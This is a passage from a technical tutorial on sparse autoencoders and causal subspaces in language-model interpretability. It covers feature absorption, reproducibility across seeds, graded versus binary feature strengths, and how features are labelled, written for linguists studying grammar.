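| taller | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

ReLU, the oldest of the common activation functions, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many features would then have small positive values like the one at "tall", so ReLU autoencoders also need an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all strengths at a token multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty removes small values as intended, but it also reduces strong ones. If only one feature is active, with strength *z*, and its ideal strength for rebuilding the vector is 1.8, the loss is (1.8 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1.8 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the best strength is 1.6, and an ideal strength of 0.2 would be reduced to zero. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, note that reducing strong values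 harms reconstruction and led researchers to develop the newer functions.

JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature, which training adjusts along with the weights. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the four values become 0, 0, 1.8 and 4.1. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it does not shrink the strong ones.

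TopK needs no penalty. At each token, it keeps the *k* largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature stays active depends on the values of the others. With *k* = 2, the value of 1.8 at "more" is kept if the next largest values are 0.9 and 0.3, but is set to zero if two other features have values of 2.5 and 3.0. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens during training, so some tokens can have more active features than others. After training, it uses one fixed threshold for all features.

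### From strengths back to a vector

Suppose the activation vector at "more" is (3.3, 1.0), again with two numbers instead of hundreds. The comparative feature has strength 1.8 and direction (0.6, 0.8), so it contributes (1.08, 1.44). The only other active feature has strength 2 and direction (1, 0), so it contributes (2, 0). The decoder adds a constant, (0.1, −0.2), which brings the sum to (3.18, 1.24). The original vector minus this sum is (0.12, −0.24), so the squared error is 0.072.

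Actual autoencoders leave out a noticeable share of the information in the activation vectors. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, with 64 active at each token. These explained 89 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors. The other 11 per cent, which no feature captures, can include weak values that the activation function removed, like the 0.2 at "tall", and information for which the dictionary has no entry. A grammatical distinction could be in that 11 per cent, so failing to find a feature for it does not show that the model lacks it.

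### What "unsupervised" means

This training is unsupervised because no one specifies what the features should represent. The autoencoder receives no information that "taller" is a comparative, or that comparatives exist. Peng and colleagues contrast this with concept bottleneck models, networks for which researchers list the concepts before training. They consider sparse autoencoders most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance. Naming a feature comes after training and relies on examples of text where the feature is active.

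Researchers nevertheless make several decisions that shape the dictionary. They choose the corpus. Among the examples Peng and colleagues list, a dictionary from speeches in the US Congress includes features for postal reform and the national debt, while one from news headlines has features for cats and for "how to" instructions. Researchers also choose the layer and component, and the features can only describe information present there. Finally, they set the number of features and, through λ or *k*, how many are active at once.

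The features depend partly on which activation vectors are selected from a given corpus. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that favours vectors far apart from one another. The second method gave features with more accurate descriptions in 79 per cent of comparisons, but worse reconstructions. The features also depend on the loss. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a penalty on overlap between decoder directions and then adapted the language model to the resulting autoencoder. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap without significantly changing the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, so good performance on a task does not identify a single dictionary.

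### Splitting and absorption

A category that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several narrower features in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with spelling, where the correct category of every token is known. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, they found two features for tokens that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Splits like this do little harm, since both features are easy to recognize and together cover the category.

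Absorption is harder to notice. In another autoencoder for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mark tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature was zero on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, a different feature was active, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms.

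To check whether this second feature also carried the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues compared its decoder direction with a linear probe for initial S. The cosine similarity was 0.12 (this is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles). That is about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so the two contributed similar amounts along the probe. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but it did not have much effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the probe from the feature's direction. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information "starts with S".

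The sparsity penalty causes this. Let "starts with S" and "short" be perpendicular directions of length one, and let the activation vector at "short" be their sum. Two separate features rebuild it with a strength of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds it just as well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. One feature is enough there because every "short" token starts with S, so the autoencoder never needs to separate the two directions. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one became zero wherever the specific one was present.

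Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the published autoencoders had first-letter features that classified tokens as well as the linear probes did. Their measure counts only cases where the main features are entirely zero and one other feature clearly replaces them, so the true rate is probably higher. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical dictionary, still uses the same first-letter tests.

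Many grammatical categories have the structure that causes absorption. Every occurrence of "children" is plural, just as every "short" starts with S. A feature for plural nouns could therefore be zero on "children" because a feature for that word includes the plural direction. A strength of zero is weak evidence that the activation vector lacks the property, especially for frequent words that are likely to have their own features.

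### Dictionary size

Leask and colleagues used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small to test whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features, as some researchers had hoped. Above the smallest sizes, the number of active features stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, while the reconstruction error kept falling.

| Features in dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
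|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Researchers then compared dictionaries by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller one. Adding one of these features usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so the feature supplied missing information. For example, the larger dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3 to it. Where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

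Smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but larger ones can also replace simple features with combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the six simpler features describe the model better.

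To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It had 2,304 features, about four of which were active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. Still, a language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

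Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. In a study of grammar, the size could determine whether "plural" has one feature, has several, or is represented only as part of the features for individual nouns. The number of features for a category is therefore a poor guide to how many distinctions the language model makes.

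### Random seeds and training data

Training starts from random weights set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same part of Pythia-160m with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

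Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. The figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160m, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries and a higher *k* reduced it.

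A feature without a counterpart can still look meaningful. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well where the feature would be active. The other dictionary had no similar feature, and the nearest available partner was active on fragments of longer words. By contrast, a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often" appeared in both dictionaries with a similarity of 0.97.

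Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 with 96 seeds, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is considerably higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the studies differ in model, site and dictionary size, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The table gives the share of features that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and in at most 5 per cent.

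| Activation function | Average number active | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU gives the most reproducible features, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but the least accurate reconstruction. More training does not make all features reproducible. With TopK, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

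The amount of training data has a large effect on how reproducible features are, even when reconstruction has almost stopped improving. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared them with a version trained on 500 million. The share of features that closely matched the full version rose from 2.2 to 16.9 to 28.9 per cent with BatchTopK, and from 28 to 41 to 47 per cent with ReLU. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full version with 5 million vectors. A dictionary can therefore do well on reconstruction, the usual check on training, while most of its features would still change with more data.

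### Untrained models and random dictionaries

It is also unclear whether a feature that makes sense to a reader reflects anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature from examples and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the randomized models as for the trained ones.

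In untrained versions of Pythia-6.9b, Heap and colleagues found features for single words such as "papers", "small" and "tasks", probably because a word enters the model as the same vector each time and random weights do not destroy the resemblance between its occurrences. These features are easy to describe, but they did not require training the model. The trained model also had features that covered many different words and could still be described accurately. Its features became less tied to individual tokens in later layers, which did not happen in the randomized models. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find only what an untrained model contains. For grammar, their result means that a feature for the word "than" is weak evidence of learned structure, while a feature that covers the comparatives of many adjectives is better evidence.

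Reproducibility distinguishes trained from randomized models more clearly than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with different seeds on a randomized GPT-2, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although feature descriptions could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder weights did. In a third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well feature descriptions predict feature activity,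 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a given concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The comparison is less damaging than these figures suggest, because the best results in reconstruction and editing came from the third version, which leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that has moved as far as that version allows is 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a direction set freely by training. When the decoder directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained was only 58 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained autoencoder. Even these scores are high for random directions, because with more than 73,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

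Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a hierarchical variant recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. This is a particular problem for syntax, where theoretically important constructions such as pseudo-clefts can be very rare.

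Tests with several seeds can't show what a dictionary has missed. TopK and BatchTopK were equally reproducible in GPT-2 but recovered very different numbers of true features in the artificial data. A feature that returns in every run is still unlikely to be an accident of the seed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

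### What recurs when single features do not

Two dictionaries can contain different features that span the same space. The three features in the earlier example lie in one plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. A second training run might produce the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Each feature would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none would count as shared, but both sets would span the same plane.

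Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the variation between seeds is of this kind. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane and let the other 80 point anywhere. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the features that almost never reappear occupy fewer dimensions than the reproducible ones. The main directions of the space these rarely reappearing features span in one run describe the corresponding features in other runs almost as well as they describe the features from that run.

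This is good evidence that the unstable features are not pure noise, but the recurring space has an effective size of about 60 per cent of all dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the reproducible features. A space that large would capture a good part of any set of directions by chance, and it is too large to interpret as one grammatical property. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

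Removing reproducible features also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features occur less often. Descriptions of unstable features often mention parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, while those of reproducible features more often refer to syntactic roles and constructions. The word "substring" occurs in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of reproducible features, and "phrase" occurs in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. This is encouraging for linguists because the features most relevant to grammar seem to be among the most reproducible.

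A feature can also be useful without being the only correct unit. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a pragmatic way to divide up the activation vectors, and other divisions may work equally well. A feature for comparatives can lead a linguist to a pattern in the model even if another dictionary has separate features for "more" and for adjectives in "-er". But the linguist could mistake one dictionary's divisions for the model's own. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever individual features are the object of study. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the most reproducible features from several runs into a new dictionary of the usual size. After brief additional training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

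## Why a causal subspace gives graded values and a sparse-autoencoder feature is mostly zero

A DAS coordinate and the strength of an SAE feature both begin as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. The autoencoder then applies a threshold that sets most feature strengths to zero, while DAS applies no threshold, so its coordinates stay graded. This difference does not show that DAS finds graded properties and autoencoders find binary ones.

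### A coordinate without a zero point

No threshold is applied to the coordinate *a*·*h* of a token's activation vector *h* along the DAS direction *a*, so every token has a value, even in a recipe or a computer program. A random direction also gives every token a value, so a spread of values is not evidence that the direction represents a graded property.

The DAS intervention uses only (*s* − *b*)·*a*, the difference between the coordinates of source and base. Suppose an unextractable verb phrase has the coordinate 5.1 and an extractable one 8.3. With the first as base and the second as source, the swap adds 3.2. Subtracting a corpus average of 9.0 from every coordinate changes the values to −3.9 and −0.7, but the swap still adds 3.2. A coordinate of zero therefore does not mean that a property is absent. Reversing *a* does not change the intervention either, so neither end of the scale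 is "on".

The scale is like temperature in degrees Celsius in that differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. Here the direction of increase is also arbitrary, so Boguraev and Mahowald ignore the sign when they correlate positions along their subspaces with the model's treatment of the gap. Because the zero and the direction are arbitrary, we cannot tell from a coordinate alone whether an opposition is privative. The swap would work equally well whether "unextractable" is the absence of a property or a property in its own right.

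Training also doesn't determine where phrases with middling ratings fall on the scale. If DAS trains only on clearly extractable and clearly unextractable phrases, the middling ones never enter the loss, so the loss would be the same whether they fell between the two classes, all at one end or beyond it. Boguraev and Mahowald use the position of these phrases as a test.

### Gate and magnitude

An SAE feature's strength has a gate, which is whether the strength is above zero, and a magnitude, which is how far above zero it is.

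The gate results from the penalty on using a feature. Suppose a feature's ideal strength for rebuilding a vector is *u*. Using it at that strength reduces the squared error by *u*², but a penalty that counts active features adds λ to the loss. Using the feature therefore lowers the total loss only if *u*² is greater than λ, so when λ is 0.25 the threshold for *u* is 0.5. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK in a similar way, from different penalties or limits combined with a ban on negative strengths. These gates are closed most of the time. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active at each token, the average feature is zero on 99.6 per cent of tokens.

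Unlike a coordinate, a feature's strength has a fixed sign and a meaningful zero. At zero, the feature adds nothing to the rebuilt vector, though the model may still represent the property, as absorption shows. The unit of strength is less well defined because, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving the strength leaves the feature's contribution unchanged. Giving all directions length one prevents this rescaling, but a strength of 1 may still mean different things in two dictionaries that scale their inputs differently.

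Above the threshold, a feature's strength is as graded as a coordinate in a causal subspace. The comparative feature in the earlier example had a strength of 1.8 at "more" and 4.1 at "taller". Calling a feature "on" or "off" only describes whether its strength passed the threshold, so it leaves out this difference.

### Whether the magnitudes carry information

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that even if a feature is active exactly when a concept is present, a full interpretation must also explain the magnitude of its activation or claim that the magnitude doesn't matter. Researchers have tested whether it matters by removing the magnitudes.

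Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries in which every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. They used SmolLM2, a family of small language models, and trained mainly transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They suspected that ordinary dictionaries hide uninterpretable information in weak activations. One ordinary feature, for example, was active on documentation of Python code when its strength was in the top 70% of its range, but on all sorts of other text when it was weaker.

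Replacing the original values with the binary dictionary's output harmed next-word prediction more than using an ordinary dictionary's output did, as expected, since a 0 or 1 can convey less than a graded value. The descriptions of binary features were more accurate on average, but in the smaller model this advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they are active. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense to a reader, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent features. In a single run on a larger model, however, binary features had more accurate descriptions even after weighting.

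Magnitudes seem to matter less for detecting a concept than for measuring a quantity. In three of the four layers that Quirke and colleagues tested, a few binary features detected concepts better than a few ordinary features did. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), which studies sparse codes outside language models, found no loss of classification accuracy when it replaced the values in TopK codes with 0 and 1. When the task was to predict a number, the same change lowered explained variance by 1 to 4 percentage points. If acceptability is a matter of degree, a linguist who records only whether a feature is active may lose information needed to measure it.

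There is also evidence that feature strengths are more than noise. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models and found that a shared feature's strengths correlate between models on the same tokens, even when each model's active features are chosen separately. But we cannot infer from this correlation how a strength of 4 differs in meaning from a strength of 2. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) leaves strengths out of its default analysis because researchers do not yet understand them well.

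The effect on the model's output need not be proportional to the feature's strength either. Setting a feature to zero and doubling it move the activation vector the same distance in opposite directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding that setting the feature to zero has a much larger effect than doubling it, and that weakening it has almost as large an effect as removing it. Later layers may therefore have something like a threshold of their own, somewhat below the feature's usual strength.

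### Features that are active on many tokens

Some SAE features are active often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. Many come in pairs whose encoder weights and decoder directions are almost exactly opposite. Such a pair can reconstruct a signed coordinate, with one feature covering positive values and the other covering negative values. If the coordinate along *d* is 3, the feature with direction *d* has strength 3 and its partner has strength 0. If the coordinate is −3, the first feature has strength 0 and its partner has strength 3, which contributes 3 × (−*d*).

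*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had found opposite pairs in GPT-2 and conjectured that they were a failure of optimization, since the less active partner always seemed uninterpretable. Sun and colleagues tested whether frequent features arise from training the autoencoder. They removed the space spanned by these features from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned hardly any frequent features. Removing an equally large set of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the frequent features reflect something in the language model's own activations. However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent features, and some may still be mixtures of rarer ones.

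Some of the features that Sun and colleagues could explain track position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. To identify these, they projected the activation vectors onto each feature's decoder direction and ignored the threshold, because the direction might contain information about position even where the feature is inactive. The projection gives a graded value even where the threshold would set the feature to zero.

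Other frequent features in early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". This distinction predicts where several of these features are active with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Broad grammatical classes cover a large share of any text, so a method that favors rarely active features is poorly suited to them.

### The effect of the threshold

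Principal components are graded even though they are computed without labels, and Sun and colleagues found that one pair of opposite SAE features consistently reproduces most of the first component. Labels can also be used to train an autoencoder, for example by tying a concept to one designated feature, but that feature still has a gate as long as the activation function stays in place.

The table applies four readouts to the same projections. None of them depends on how the researcher found the direction.

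| Projection | No threshold | One-sided threshold at 0.5 | Two-sided threshold at 0.5 | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | −2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

The two-sided threshold shows that a gate can allow negative values. AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the *k* entries furthest from zero in either direction. In their example, one feature is positive at "man" and negative at "woman". They report better reconstruction than with TopK in four language models, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse reconstruction on the activations of real models and suggests that differences in training may explain this.

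The two ends of a signed scale aren't necessarily opposites. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained features with a two-sided threshold and had the examples from each side judged blind. Many features were active on both sides, but few showed an opposition that could be named. When they intervened, however, a single signed feature could push the output in either direction, which a pair of "opposite" one-sided features could not do. A DAS direction may likewise control the prediction in both directions even though the corpus examples at its two ends have no natural contrast.

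A single gate can also control several graded values. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) apply the threshold to groups of directions and let the coordinates within an active group vary freely. In Mistral-7B, the names of the months form a ring in calendar order. One group captures the whole ring, while an ordinary autoencoder splits it across at least a dozen features. A set of features that switch on and off can therefore reflect a continuous arrangement. Whether the measured values are mostly zero or graded does not establish whether the underlying variable is binary or continuous.

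### Graded coordinates from binary features

An SAE expresses an activation vector as a sum of decoder directions *d*ᵢ with strengths *z*ᵢ, plus a constant *c* and a remainder *r* that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Projecting this sum onto a DAS direction gives

*a*·*h* = *z*₁(*a*·*d*₁) + *z*₂(*a*·*d*₂) + … + *z*ₘ(*a*·*d*ₘ) + *a*·*c* + *a*·*r*.

Each feature's strength is zero or positive, and it is multiplied by the overlap between the feature's direction and *a*, which can be negative. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports evidence of meaningful negative overlaps for directions that researchers add to change a model's behaviour. An SAE encoder applied to such a direction would miss these negative overlaps.

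Now suppose only three features overlap with *a*, and each has a strength of either 0 or 1. The first marks movement in the first verb and has a weight of 2. The second marks events that follow one another and has a weight of 1. The third marks an object after the first verb and has a weight of −1.5. If we leave out the constant and the remainder, the three features can give eight different coordinates.

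| Verb phrase | Movement | Sequence | Object | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hates art and loves | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| opened the door and saw | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| sings and paints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drives trucks and repairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| woke up and heard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| climbed the hill and saw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| swims and studies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| went out and bought | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

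The features and weights are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Ten binary features can give the coordinate up to 1,024 values, which would look continuous on a plot. If people's judgements depend on the same properties, their ratings will correlate well with the coordinate, even though each property is either present or absent.

One could reasonably reply that a sum is a graded variable if later layers use only the sum. In that case, other things being equal, the model should make similar predictions about the gap for phrases that have nearly the same coordinate but different active features. If the predictions differ consistently, the coordinate is a graded readout of several variables, and the model does not treat it as one quantity.

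Two simpler mechanisms, noise and averaging, also produce intermediate values. Suppose unextractable phrases have a true value of 0 and extractable ones a true value of 1, and that other information in the activation vector adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About a quarter of the observed values will then fall between 0.25 and 0.75. As an example of averaging, if a verb phrase has a coordinate of 3 in the 30 per cent of sentences where the model treats it as extractable, and −1 in the rest, its average coordinate is 0.2, although no individual sentence has a value near that.

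### Tests for a graded variable

Plotting the value for each sentence can reveal a mixture that averages hide. In the last example, the plot would show one cluster at 3 and another at −1. A single cluster does not rule out a mixture, because two normal distributions of equal size and width form separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The noise example above is exactly at this limit, so it would show one peak.

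Intermediate items that were absent from training provide a stronger test. If the variable is binary and the noise is unrelated to the items, each item's average over many sentences should fall at one of two values. A reliable order among these items is evidence against a single binary variable, but a sum of binary features would also produce it. Researchers can distinguish a graded variable from such a sum by changing one property at a time. In the table, adding sequence always raises the coordinate by 1. Equal steps like this, with no values in between, would suggest a sum of binary features.

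A representation can be both graded and categorical. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several predictions about the distances between activation vectors for numbers. A continuous account predicts that distance depends only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms, while a mixed account adds a jump wherever the number of digits changes. The mixed account fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its best correlation was 0.94 around 10, against 0.92 for the continuous account, and 0.68 against 0.44 around 100. Cacioli found no such effect at 15 or at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures. The models have a graded scale of number with category boundaries that come from the written form. A DAS coordinate for extractability could likewise be graded within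 each class and jump between classes.

Another test is to move the activation vector along the direction in small steps and measure the output at each step. A graded variable should change the output gradually, while a binary one should produce little change and then a sudden switch. Published results include both patterns. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) moved activation vectors along single directions for properties such as year of birth. The model's answers shifted steadily, but there were large side effects on other properties. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a Llama model towards moral concerns such as care and fairness. For three of the five concerns, a straight line explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the response.

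By contrast, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved in 50 small steps from one prompt's activation vector to another's and identified regions within which the output hardly changes. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports separate regions of this kind along directions for specific meanings, and found that steering moves activations from one region to the next. These regions make the test harder to interpret. If the model resists small disturbances in general, a sudden switch along the extractability direction may have little to do with extractability, so the researcher needs to compare it with other directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) offers a suitable measure, which is the smallest rotation of an activation vector towards a direction that makes later layers respond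 noticeably. A gradual response is also ambiguous, because the intermediate values that the researcher creates may never occur in ordinary text.

The size of the steps must also be the same for every item. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) studied how readily a weak word suggests that a stronger one is false. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", while "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho sorted such words into five grades and shifted the vectors of higher-grade words further towards the "not all" type of reading. The words' readings before and after this shift correlated at 0.27 to 0.39. When every word received the same shift, the correlation was close to zero. Cho concludes that the models encode these degrees, but the graded shifts themselves introduced differences between the words. Cho also steered extracted vectors outside the model's normal processing,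 so the experiment provides no evidence about how later layers would respond.

### Double-object and prepositional-object sentences

Gradience can also appear without a trained direction. English speakers can say "She gave the boy the book", with two objects, or "She gave the book to the boy", with a prepositional object. The choice depends on what the speaker has already mentioned and on the verb. For example, "explain" and "donate" resist the double-object form. Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, tested whether Pythia-1.4B separates the two constructions more clearly when a sentence fits its construction better.

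Rakshit and Goldberg used 5,000 pairs of sentences with 200 verbs, for which people had indicated on a slider how strongly they preferred one version. They sorted the sentences into five tiers by strength of preference, from sentences such as "Maria asked him some questions" at the top to sentences such as "Michael took the woman the blanket", where people had little preference, at the bottom. The researchers then averaged the activation vectors over each sentence, reduced them to 150 principal components and scaled them to length one. This procedure uses no labels for construction or preference.

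Their main measure, energy distance, compares two sets of vectors. It is calculated by doubling the average distance between members of different sets, subtracting the average distance within each set (including each point's zero distance to itself), and taking the square root. On a line, the sets {0, 2} and {4, 6} give √(2 × 4 − 1 − 1) = √6 ≈ 2.45, while {0, 2} and {1, 3}, whose ranges overlap, give √(2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1) = 1. A second measure divides the space into 1,000 cells and compares how the two constructions are spread across them.

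At nearly every layer, the two constructions were furthest apart in the top tier, and the separation shrank with each lower tier. On the second measure, the top tier reached about 0.6 out of a possible 0.69. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. No training pushed the constructions apart, so the flexibility of DAS cannot explain the result. The result therefore provides independent support for graded representations of grammar.

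However, the study measures groups of sentences, and differences between groups can be graded even when individual sentences are not. If 90 per cent of the top tier were typical examples and this share fell steadily to 10 per cent in the bottom tier, the separation would also decrease gradually, even with only two kinds of sentence. The study also did not intervene in the model, so it doesn't show that the differences affect predictions.

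Vocabulary may also contribute. In the top tier, each sentence uses the construction it favours, so the double-object and prepositional sets contain different verbs and different kinds of objects. Averaging over all tokens preserves these differences. Rakshit and Goldberg consider them part of the phenomenon, because they regard constructions as pairings of form and meaning that speakers learn together with their typical words. To separate the construction from its vocabulary, a linguist could compare the two versions of each pair, which share the same verb and objects, and check whether the distance between them still grows with the strength of the preference.

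## Naming a sparse-autoencoder feature from its top-activating examples

SAE features are unnamed after training, so researchers usually work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

### From corpus to label

The researcher runs a corpus through the language model and the autoencoder, records how strongly the feature activates at each token, and ranks the passages by the feature's highest activation in each. The researcher then reads the top passages, looks for something they share, and writes a short label, such as "comparative adjectives and adverbs".

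The label is a hypothesis, and researchers commonly test it in two ways. One is to check on new text whether the feature is active where the label fits and inactive where it doesn't. The other is steering, or adding the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector while the model generates text. If the label is right, that text should shift towards what the label describes.

Dictionaries with tens of thousands of features are too large to label by hand, so a second language model, the explainer, labels them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The explainer receives the sentences that activate a feature most strongly, often only five, and sometimes a few that activate it more weakly. It then writes a description of the feature.

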